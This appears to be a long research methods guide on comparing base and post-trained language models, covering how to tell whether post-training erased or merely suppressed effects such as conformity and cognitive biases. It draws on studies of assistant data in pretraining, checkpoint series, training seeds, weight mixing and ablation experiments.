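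Some control trials can show that a model is answering without regard to the question. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time to "Did Marta move the wine?" and 85% of the time when asked whether she left it where it was, its answers hardly depend on the question, though the first result alone would suggest that it understands the story. Researchers who test whether models can detect changes in their own internal states count false alarms for the same reason. Scoring should therefore use the difference between how often the model says "yes" when that is the right answer and how often it says "yes" when the right answer is "no".

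The survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues shows why harmless changes are useful too. They tested for acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, and the Llama 2 7B base model's answers shifted by 1.9 in the human direction (p = 0.021). But typos and scrambled letters in the same questions shifted its answers by 3.9 to 4.8 in the opposite direction. Because these harmless changes had larger effects, the 1.9 is poor evidence of acquiescence. The same model's shift of 24.9 when the answer options were reversed is much more secure, because none of the typo conditions in that test produced a significant change.

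The effect of option order on the Llama 2 base models may come from a preference for particular letters. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put census-style questions to base models and randomised the order of the options. Averaged over these orders, the answers were close to uniform for every question and model size. The apparent differences between questions had come mainly from biases such as a preference for the letter A. If the Llama 2 base models had the same preference, reversing the options would shift their answers even if the options' content had no effect. Post-training would still have changed their behaviour, but by removing a letter preference rather than a human-like preference for options at the top of the list. Giving the top option a different letter in some trials would distinguish between these two preferences.

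It also helps to read past the first token, since a base model may continue with an explanation of why its answer is wrong. Chan and colleagues add that it may turn the question and its answer into the start of a new question about whether that answer is true or false. A score based on the first token would miss both. A researcher can generate a sentence or two for a random sample of items in each condition and count how often the later text withdraws or reframes the answer. Base models also often continue with an unrelated question after answering, which is harmless.

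### Rewriting the task as a document

If a base model fails these checks, the researcher can change the prompt so that an answer is its natural continuation. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues) presents an evaluation method designed for base models because they often do not answer questions in the required form. These formatting failures make results unstable early in pretraining and cause base models to score lower than their tuned versions.

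Aher and colleagues rewrote several classic experiments as records of what a participant did. One record described someone asking Ms. Olson whether a sentence was grammatical, gave the sentence, and ended with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was" for the model to complete. For Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks, the document described each step and the model wrote what the participant did next. Base models are well suited to this format because pretraining text contains many such reports.

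This changes what the experiment measures, because the model now predicts what Ms. Olson would say. It may reproduce a human bias because it has learned that people have it. That is acceptable for a claim about text, but it does not show that the model's own judgements are biased. The tuned model should receive the same document. Otherwise, the comparison will mix up the effect of post-training with the difference between answering for oneself and predicting someone else's answer. In famous experiments, the model may also recall the published result, so Aher and colleagues wrote new materials for three of their four experiments, including an obedience scenario that they ran in addition to Milgram's.

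### Few-shot examples

*Few-shot prompting* puts some completed examples before the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even one example could raise the answer mass. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) used examples for all its base models because they cannot solve certain complex tasks without them. It calls a direct comparison with tuned models unfair, since a few examples prepare a model far less than instruction tuning does, so it looked mainly at whether base and tuned models succeed on the same tasks.

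In a behavioural experiment, examples can also determine whether the effect appears. A base model may appear to conform if the examples show participants agreeing with a mistaken group, or appear immune if they show participants resisting, because it is continuing the pattern. It may also favour B when three of four examples end in "B". Chan and colleagues consider examples an unreliable way to ensure that a base model is trying to answer, because it may copy only their format or the frequency of each answer. Aher and colleagues used no examples, so that a model could not repeat results it had just seen.

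Examples are safest when they show the answer format and nothing about the effect being tested. For a conformity experiment, they could be simple questions with no group present, with each answer letter correct equally often. Both models should receive the same examples, and the researcher should repeat the experiment with at least one other set. Adding examples can reverse the outcome of a comparison, as Munjal and colleagues found on school mathematics, so the result without examples is also worth reporting wherever the answer mass is high enough.

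### Light tuning as a bridge

A more drastic option is to train the base model just enough for it to respond to questions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that this takes surprisingly little training. In *response tuning*, they trained base models on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted, so the training data never paired a response with its instruction.

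Another language model then compared the results with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. For Llama 2 7B, the response-tuned model won 43.3% of comparisons and the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, the response-tuned model won 43.7% and the base model won 4.7%.

Base models seem to have much of the ability to match responses to instructions before any tuning. The Llama base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models rank good responses sensibly but give other kinds of text a higher probability than any of them. So a base model that writes useless replies may still pass a positive control based on probabilities.

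Training on a single narrow task also helped. Llama models trained only on school mathematics won 23.7% of comparisons on general instructions, though training on chess games left them no better than the base model. Llama 2's pretraining may have included instruction data, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and its results were similar.

These findings suggest a bridging control for matched comparisons, though Hewitt and colleagues did not test it. The researcher would response-tune the base model, then run the experiment on the original base model, the response-tuned model and the developer's tuned model. If the effect is 0.70 in the response-tuned model and 0.05 in the developer's, then learning to respond to questions did not remove it, and something else in the developer's post-training probably did. If the effect is near zero in both tuned models, it may never have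 existed, or learning to respond may have been enough to remove it.

The closest precedents concern benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on a knowledge test and 19 on school mathematics. Both gaps fell to about half a point after every model was trained on the same task-related data. Wang and Heckel (2026) used a short round of reinforcement learning for a similar purpose in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Tuned versions of one mathematics model had beaten their base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap nearly vanished once all of them received this training.

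Neither method transfers directly to behavioural effects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples, which is not light training. Training a model on correct answers to a reasoning task could also remove the bias under study. Wang and Heckel's method rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In a conformity experiment, that could turn a slight lean towards the group into near-total conformity, or erase the lean.

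The results of light tuning also depend on the training data. When Wang and Heckel trained one small base model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source. A bridging control therefore needs several training sets, none of which involve the effect being studied. Even neutral training responses have a careful, helpful style, so the lightly tuned model is already partly an assistant.

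For experiments scored on written text, another of Hewitt and colleagues' methods avoids training altogether. They multiplied the base model's next-word probabilities by those of a small hand-written program, which gradually made it more likely that the response would end, discouraged repetition and adjusted 15 words. This won 24.4% of comparisons for Llama 2 7B. If r(w) is the score the program gives to word w, the log-odds between two answers a and b become

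new log-odds = base log-odds + r(a) − r(b)

At the first word of a response, the program gives the same score to any two ordinary words outside its list of 15. The log-odds between them therefore stay the same as in the base model, so the program can make the later text more readable without changing an effect measured at the first word.

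## Checking that the base model is untuned and the pair is matched

If a base model answers questions readily without worked examples or light tuning, its developer may have already trained it on questions and answers. It may therefore share some of the tuned model's tendencies, including the one that hides the effect. The comparison is also flawed if the tuned model was trained from a different checkpoint than the base model being tested.

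### How assistant data gets into base models

Some developers deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they did this to improve instruction following, as in earlier Qwen models. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) proposes a general method that adds synthetic instructions and responses to ordinary text.

Others add such data during *midtraining*, a short round of training on selected data after the main pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues kept instruction data out of Olmo 3's main pretraining but included it in the 100 billion tokens of midtraining. About 1.1% of these tokens came from the fine-tuning data of an earlier assistant, Tulu 3, and 5% from Flan, a large collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. Another 8.3% were reasoning traces, mostly step-by-step reasoning generated by tuned models. Together,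 these sources made up only about 0.2% of the base model's training data, but they came near the end of training, when models seem to memorise most. Even this small share changed the model's behaviour. In a trial run without the instructions and traces, its average score on mathematics fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

Tuned models also generate ordinary pretraining text. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using tuned Qwen2 models to generate text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and to filter other text. The data supplier for Trinity Large, Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter model, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

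Finally, the web now contains many chatbot conversations. Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Its developers also scored web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations. They repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, which may have favoured pages that read like an assistant's answers.

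Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* claims that most released base models were trained on some instruction data. The company was promoting a checkpoint trained without any, so it had a reason to say this, but the Qwen2 and Olmo 3 reports confirm it for two model families that researchers often use.

### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna. The tests used 100 harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

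| Models | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 48% | 3% |
| Chat | 90% | 3% |

The base models refused harmful requests 45 points more often than harmless ones, compared with 87 points for the chat models. About half of the chat models' selectivity was therefore present before post-training, although researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

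Many refusals by the Qwen and Gemma base models read like those of a chat model. Their developers trained both after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the models may have learned this style from its outputs. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before then. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations.

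LLaMA 1 refused about as often as the three newer base models did on average, so chatbot text in the training data isn't needed to explain the refusal rate. People decline requests in ordinary text too. The assistant-like wording of the newer models' refusals is harder to explain without chatbot text. But this contrast in wording depends on one older model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction, and its bluntness may partly reflect its lower ability.

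The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". When the prompt first described a helpful AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though it often claimed to be unable to help rather than unwilling. In the main study, Vicuna's usual prompt included this description but the LLaMA 1 base model's prompt did not, so the prompt may explain some of the gap between them. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates.

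### How this can look like absence

Imagine a version of the base model whose pretraining data contained no assistant material, and call its effect E_clean. The total change from there to the tuned model is

E_clean − E_tuned = (E_clean − E_base) + (E_base − E_tuned)

A matched comparison measures only the second bracket, D. Suppose E_clean is 0.80, E_base is 0.08 and E_tuned is 0.05. Training on assistant material has reduced the effect by 0.75 in total, but D is only 0.03. Both released models show almost no effect, so the researcher may conclude that pretraining on human text never produces the tendency. Post-training did not cause this null result, but it would be a mistake to infer absence, because training on assistant material had already suppressed the tendency in the base model.

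If the base model has absorbed only part of it, the comparison will underestimate the change. With E_base at 0.40, D would be 0.35, less than half of the full 0.75.

Assistant data in pretraining is less of a problem when the base model shows the effect and the tuned model doesn't, because the data hasn't hidden the effect in the base model. For example, the Qwen 2.5 base models in Ren and Wang's study showed strong priming even though their pretraining included text written by tuned models. If anything, base models trained on less of this text might have shown a larger D.

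If both models show an effect typical of assistants, such as refusing requests or disclaiming feelings, the base model may have learned it from assistant text. The effect would then predate post-training, but it would not be evidence of what models learn from human writing.

### What makes a pair matched

A pair is matched if the developer's stated post-training is the only difference between the two models, so the tuned model must have been trained from that exact base checkpoint. Names alone don't establish this. Arcee AI released three versions of Trinity Large: TrueBase, saved after 10 trillion tokens; Base, saved after all 17 trillion; and Preview, a lightly tuned chat model. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes TrueBase as free of instruction data. But a researcher who compared it with Preview would attribute the effects of another 7 trillion tokens of pretraining to post-training.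 It is better to compare TrueBase with Base to see what late pretraining changed, and Base with Preview to see what post-training changed.

Olmo 3's developers ran midtraining twice for the larger model, using different random seeds, and merged the results, so a checkpoint from either run alone is not the tuned model's direct ancestor.

Developers can list the base model they started from on a model's Hugging Face page. The page for the tuned Qwen3.5 9B, for example, lists Qwen3.5-9B-Base. This is useful evidence that the tuned model came from that base, but it doesn't show every step in between. A developer might have continued pretraining on code or medical text before tuning, and D would then include the effects of that extra pretraining too.

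*Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, causes a similar problem. Vicuna's developers tuned LLaMA 1 on users' conversations with ChatGPT. If LLaMA 1 shows an effect and Vicuna doesn't, the absence may come from ChatGPT. Researchers can account for this because Vicuna's developers disclosed their data, but undisclosed distillation could lead them to attribute an absence to the wrong training method.

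The two models must also be the same size. A model of another size from the same family is a poor substitute, because its pretraining data may differ too. Yang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens chosen with a looser quality threshold, and the other standard models on about 7 trillion. If the developer never released the right base model, the researcher has to rely on tests of the tuned model.

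If the tokenisers differ, a scored word may be one token for one model and two for the other. Developers sometimes add chat markers to the vocabulary during post-training, which doesn't affect the comparison as long as ordinary text still splits the same way. Running every item through both tokenisers will show whether it does.

A difference in numerical precision is easy to overlook when one of the models runs on a company's servers. Arcee AI's online service initially ran Trinity's Preview model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Comparing that version with a base model run at 16 bits would mix the effects of rounding and post-training. Rounding usually changes probabilities only slightly, but the shifts in log-odds that reveal a suppressed effect can be small too. Running both models locally at the same precision avoids the problem.

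### Choosing a model family

No recent model family is both fully documented and free of assistant data. The table shows what developers have disclosed about several families that a researcher might use in late 2026.

| Family | What is public | Known influence of tuned models on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Data, code and checkpoints from all stages | Instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining, with exact amounts |
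| OLMo 2 | Data, code and thousands of checkpoints | Flan instructions in the late data mix |
| Marin, Apertus | Data from the stages of training | Researchers can search the data |
| Trinity Large | Weights from three stages | No instruction data in TrueBase, but large amounts of synthetic text in the training mix |
| Qwen2, Qwen 2.5 | Final weights and general descriptions of the data | Instruction data in Qwen2; text written by tuned models in both |
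| Gemma 2 | Final weights and a general description of the data | Not fully known; Google also filtered out unsafe text |

Olmo 3 is the best choice for most matched comparisons, even though its base models were trained on a lot of assistant text. Researchers can find out what that text was and search it for material related to the effect. The search is worthwhile because Ettinger and colleagues found complete benchmark test sets in some of their midtraining sources, and classic psychology experiments could be there too. They kept instruction data out of the main pretraining stage, so a checkpoint from the end of that stage provides a cleaner baseline with the same size and tokeniser. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an equally open earlier generation, which researchers can use to test whether a result holds for a second set of models.

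TrueBase is cleaner in one respect, but at 398 billion parameters it is too large for many research groups. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* has only 26 billion parameters and also predates the late training phase, though it may still have been trained on instructions.

Qwen and Gemma models are still useful for showing that an effect exists in a base model and disappears after tuning. They are much less useful for showing that an effect is absent, because researchers cannot inspect the training data to rule out an earlier influence. Removing text from the training data matters as well as adding it, as Gemma 2 shows. If a filter takes out most examples of a behaviour, the base model may never learn it, and then neither model in the pair will show an effect.

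### Checking a base model for assistant influence

The first thing to check is the pretraining data section of the developer's report. It matters more than the model's label, because "pretrained only" often means just that the model has not had a separate post-training stage. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* describes that checkpoint as saved before any instruction tuning, but the company claims "no instruction data" only for TrueBase. Useful search terms include "midtraining", "annealing" (lowering the learning rate late in training, often with a new data mix), "synthetic" and "instruction".

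Chat markers are another clue. Chan and colleagues assume that these markers do not appear in pretraining data, but Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" and says on the same page that it trained the markers to make later fine-tuning easier. In the refusal study, the Qwen 1.5 base model handled its chat template without difficulty, which suggests that its training data may have included similar conversations.

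A base model that fails with a chat template may still have been trained on plenty of assistant data. When Ettinger and colleagues included the template's markers in midtraining, the model kept producing them in its answers, and its measured score on school mathematics fell from 49 to 0. They therefore separated the turns of the Tulu 3 conversations with blank lines. Olmo 3's base models were trained on more than a million such conversations without learning the markers, so a check that looked only for markers would miss this training.

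A more direct test is to let the base model write without a prompt. The researcher gives it only the start-of-text marker, samples at least 1,000 passages from the model's unmodified probabilities, and counts those that contain questions with assistant-style answers, refusals, or phrases such as "as an AI language model". Tulu 3 conversations make up about 0.6% of the documents in Olmo 3's midtraining. If the base model reproduced them at that rate, a sample of 100 passages would contain none more than half the time, while a sample of 1,000 would contain about six. The real rate could be much lower, so finding none is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on such conversations.

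The researcher can also give the model openings in which the speaker describes their purpose or character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave such openings to the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models while pushing their internal states in the direction that marks the assistant character in the tuned versions. The base models tended to write as helpful people, and the association with being an AI seems to come mainly from post-training. A kind, professional voice is therefore not a warning sign in itself, because people write that way too. A base model that often introduces itself as an AI assistant without any hint in the prompt was probably trained on a lot of assistant text.

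None of these tests shows whether assistant text changed the effect under study, but an older base model can help show this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used OpenAI's davinci-002 as its main base model because it is relatively "clean", whereas newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' outputs. But davinci-002 runs only on OpenAI's servers, and the company can withdraw it. Pythia and LLaMA 1 are safer choices because researchers can keep their own copies.

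If the older model shows the effect and the newer base model doesn't, the newer one may have learned the suppression during pretraining, so a claim of absence would be premature. But the models also differ in size, data and ability, so the older model can't replace the matched base model in calculating D. If neither shows the effect, absence becomes more plausible, provided the older model passes the same positive controls and comprehension items. Pythia 12B might fail them, since it often wrote nonsense in reply to the harmful requests.

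## Finding which stage of training changed the effect

Even with a clean base model and a properly matched pair, the researcher has only two measurements, one from before post-training and one from after it. Most developers run supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in between, so D is the sum of the changes made at each stage. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) notes that its own comparisons of base and final models "bundle stages and cannot locate a change". If the developer has released checkpoints from between the stages, the researcher can run the experiment on each one to see where the effect changes.

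### Reading a series of checkpoints

In this invented series, the effect is again how far a unanimous group moves a model's log-odds towards the group's answer. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.10.

| Checkpoint | Effect | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80 | |
| After SFT | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| After DPO | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 0.35 | +0.30 |

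DPO nearly eliminated the effect, and reinforcement learning then brought part of it back. Someone who tested only the base and final models would see neither change, and would conclude from a D of 0.45 that post-training roughly halved the effect. If the developer had stopped after DPO, the released model would have given a null result.

The partial return of conformity suggests that DPO had more likely suppressed the tendency than erased it. This assumes that the reinforcement learning only rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which would be unlikely to teach conformity from scratch. But this training might also have made the model rely more on any answer in the prompt, which would produce the same result. The return itself is uncertain. If the estimates are independent, it is 2.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03), and correcting for the three steps tested raises the p-value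 to 0.10.

Real effects strengthen and weaken between training stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tulu 3 models had learned from their SFT data. Later stages strengthened some habits and suppressed others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not remove them.

Other series show a sharp drop at one stage. When a language model plays a game and makes an illegal move, the program running the game usually adds the move and an error message to the transcript and asks again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record often makes small models more likely to repeat the move. In the OLMo 2 1B series, the base model already showed this effect, and DPO removed most of it. Gumaan gave every checkpoint the same plain transcript, with turns labelled "Referee:" and "Player:", so a format change cannot explain the drop.

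*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested the larger OLMo 2 7B for advice that neglects the user's goal. One form of this failure occurred in 52.3% of cases in the base model, 52.3% after SFT and 13.8% after DPO. SFT could still have changed the results on individual items without changing the overall rate.

### What the name of a stage leaves out

A single series of checkpoints cannot show whether DPO itself caused a drop that appears after the DPO stage, because each stage combines a training method with a dataset. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compared two lines of the Olmo 3 family, Instruct for chat and Think for step-by-step reasoning. A bias towards harmless options rose sharply at DPO in the 32B Instruct line, but stayed near the base model's level throughout the Think line, which went through the same stages. The preference data for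 Instruct ranked chat responses, while the data for Think contrasted a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. This suggests that the data, rather than DPO itself, caused the increase, although the two lines differ in other ways too.

The researcher also has to compare the checkpoints in the order they were trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the SFT stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. A researcher who compares the base model directly with Instruct-SFT would therefore treat two rounds of training as one.

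Results also don't always carry over from one model size to another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

A stage may also have no effect because it involved hardly any training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how much a hint such as "I think the answer is B" raises the probability of a wrong option. Reinforcement learning strengthened this effect in the 8B version of Tulu 3 but left it unchanged in the 70B version (−0.001, 95% interval ±0.002). The estimate is precise, but the released update changed the 70B model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's. Gupta and colleagues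 point out that the result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that size.

### Exchanging datasets between base models

A series follows one base model through one set of data. To find out whether the base model or the data matters more, a researcher can train several base models on several datasets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu 2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had tuned it on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset separately, which they call *cross-tuning*. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added weights.

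They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. Thirty came from a benchmark of management decisions with 1,000 test cases per bias. In its anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and the treatment version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive values in the human direction. These three biases show different patterns, with each score averaged over three seeds:

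| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Endowment | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and framing depended mostly on the base model, and swapping the data hardly changed them. The endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) depended on both the base model and the data, at least in OLMo.

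Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models trained on the same dataset were 1.24 apart on average, and models trained on different datasets were 1.28 apart. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for no grouping and 1 for tight, well-separated groups, was 0.104 when they grouped models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by dataset. Only the grouping by base was significant.

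The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlap heavily. When Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the grouping by dataset also became significant, but it was still weaker than the grouping by base model (0.034 against 0.066). They found the same ordering in six models that other teams had trained from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so this test could not have reached significance at the 5% level.

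Neither base model showed a clear belief bias before tuning (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03). Yet the base model largely determined the direction of the bias after tuning, regardless of the tuning dataset. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and tuning brings out, though the base models may also just have been poor at the task. In either case, a null result in a base model does not show that pretraining had no influence on the tuned model's behaviour.

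In this study, the effect of "the base model" combines the effects of size, architecture and pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their cross-tuning could not have detected a change like the one in both OLMo 2 series above, where DPO removed most of the effect.

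### One tuned model is one draw

Changing only the seed, with the same base model and data, often changed the result. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was 0.08 to 0.13 in the four combinations. This is about as large as the biases, whose average distance from zero was 0.07 to 0.11, though Itzhak and colleagues call the variability moderate.

For individual biases, the random seed could determine whether an effect appeared. Across three seeds, T5 trained on Flan had in-group bias scores of −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67, and OLMo trained on Tulu 2 had status-quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within ±0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, in 26 of the 120 combinations of benchmark bias, base model and dataset, one seed gave a null result while another gave a score at least 0.20 from zero, so a researcher who had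 only the model with the null result would have reported that the effect was absent.

A developer's released model also usually comes from a single training seed. If a training recipe produces an average effect of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds, about a quarter of the models trained with it would score within ±0.088. A null result in one of those models would be real and would matter to anyone using it, but it would be due to the seed rather than the recipe. Testing more items on that model cannot distinguish between the two.

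Averaging over seeds removes only some of the differences between training runs. The retrained models' mean scores correlated with those of the developer's tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developer's OLMo had an endowment effect of −0.01, while the three retrained versions had −0.49, −0.49 and −0.66. Because the three retrained versions had similar effects, the gap is more likely to come from LoRA or another difference in the training settings than from the seed.

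Results from larger models can also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35B model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the recipes in the study, which invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They estimate that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time, so some behaviours are much more stable than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each model with different seeds. One harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, but fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case.

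### Mixing base and tuned weights

Many developers release only a base model and a final one. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, used a substitute for the missing checkpoints called *partial adaptation*. It subtracts the base weights from the tuned weights and adds only a fraction λ of the difference back to the base model:

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base)

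The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. İrsoy and colleagues varied λ in steps of one eighth for 18 pairs of base and tuned models, and tested them on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Every pair did best at a λ below 1, and in 17 of them the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 after tuning and 61.9 halfway between. The mixtures that did best on these tasks were worse at following open-ended instructions.

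İrsoy and colleagues measured task performance. They did not test whether a behavioural effect fades along the same line, and they left the comparison with real training checkpoints to future work. A researcher could still run a behavioural experiment on each mixture, but should interpret the resulting curve carefully.

A smooth decline in the effect as λ rises doesn't show that the effect faded gradually during training, because each mixture contains the same fraction of the SFT changes as of the DPO and reinforcement learning changes. In the invented series, the effect would go from 0.80 to 0.35 along the line and might never come near 0.05, its value after DPO.

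An abrupt loss of the effect could mean that some other response, such as refusing, becomes the most likely once λ passes a threshold. But the loss can also look abrupt because the researcher recorded only the most likely answer, which switches all at once even if the log-odds fall steadily. The researcher should therefore plot the log-odds before concluding that the model changed abruptly.

An effect that returns at λ = 0.75 does not prove suppression. That mixture is one quarter base model, so the base weights could have brought back a tendency that post-training had erased. Mixtures cannot distinguish suppression from erasure, whether the curve is smooth or abrupt.

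Some mixtures do not work as language models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured how well mixtures predict text. For four ordinary pairs, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, prediction improved steadily from the tuned model to the base model. For the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had gone through further pretraining, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats partway between the two models. An increase that large means the model gives the actual next token less than a five-hundredth of its former probability on average. An effect would vanish in such a mixture simply because the model no longer works, so each mixture needs the same positive controls and answer-mass check as a base model.

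### Tuning the base model with and without the ingredient

The best evidence about what removed an effect comes from an experiment on the training itself. The researcher tunes the base model twice, with and without the suspected component, and keeps everything else the same. In the conformity example, the component might be preference pairs in which the better response corrects the user. If the effect disappears only when these pairs are included, they removed it, at least in this training setup.

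Deleting the pairs would also shorten the training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids this problem. It trained models on 64,000 examples in a fixed order and varied only the treatment of 1,600 of them. One version left them out and another counted them double. Two more kept the instructions but replaced the responses, one with refusals and the other with compliant answers. These last two versions have the same instructions and the same number of examples, so they differ only in the responses the model learns from.

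Each version needs several seeds. To detect a difference of δ between two versions with 80% power at the 5% level, when seeds vary with a standard deviation of s, the number of training runs per version is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)²

With s = 0.10 and δ = 0.15, each version needs seven runs. Ingredients with stronger effects need fewer. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tuned the small model GPT-2 on several versions of a text corpus to change its preference between two grammatical constructions. The version that amplified the evidence shifted the preference by 0.73 on average, and the control version shifted it by 0.03. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.07 and 0.03, and the direction was the same for all five seeds.

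The same design can separate the effect of a training method from that of its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They also compared five training sequences, all of which began with SFT because the base models first had to learn to reply with an option number. On questions covered in training, the models' preferences became more one-sided than the data. This exaggeration was weakest when reinforcement learning followed DPO and much stronger when DPO came last.

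Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that Llama 3.1 8B had already learned. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data made the model neutral whatever its starting point. DPO on balanced data left it close to where it had started, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. So when an effect does not change at the DPO stage, DPO may have preserved an effect that SFT on the same opinions might have removed.

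An untuned control is not enough, because ordinary assistant training can change an effect without targeting it. Gupta and colleagues tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 generic examples without misleading hints. In chat format, the tuned model followed such hints at least as often as a model trained on the full Tulu 3 SFT mixture of 939,000 examples. If they had compared the untuned base model only with the fully trained one, they might have looked for the cause in some special part of the mixture.

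Researchers can rerun a developer's whole recipe for only a few model families. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) chose OLMo 2 7B because its developers had released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It could therefore start from the SFT checkpoint and rerun only the DPO stage after changing some of the 378,341 preference pairs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning stages with the developers' own scripts and changed little in the code except to save extra checkpoints. If a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can show that a suspected ingredient is enough to remove the effect from its base model, but not that the developer used that ingredient.

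## Testing the tuned model itself for a suppressed effect

A training experiment can show which preference pairs made a model stop conforming, but not whether they erased the tendency or suppressed it. In either case the base model conforms and the tuned model doesn't, however many items or checkpoints the researcher adds.

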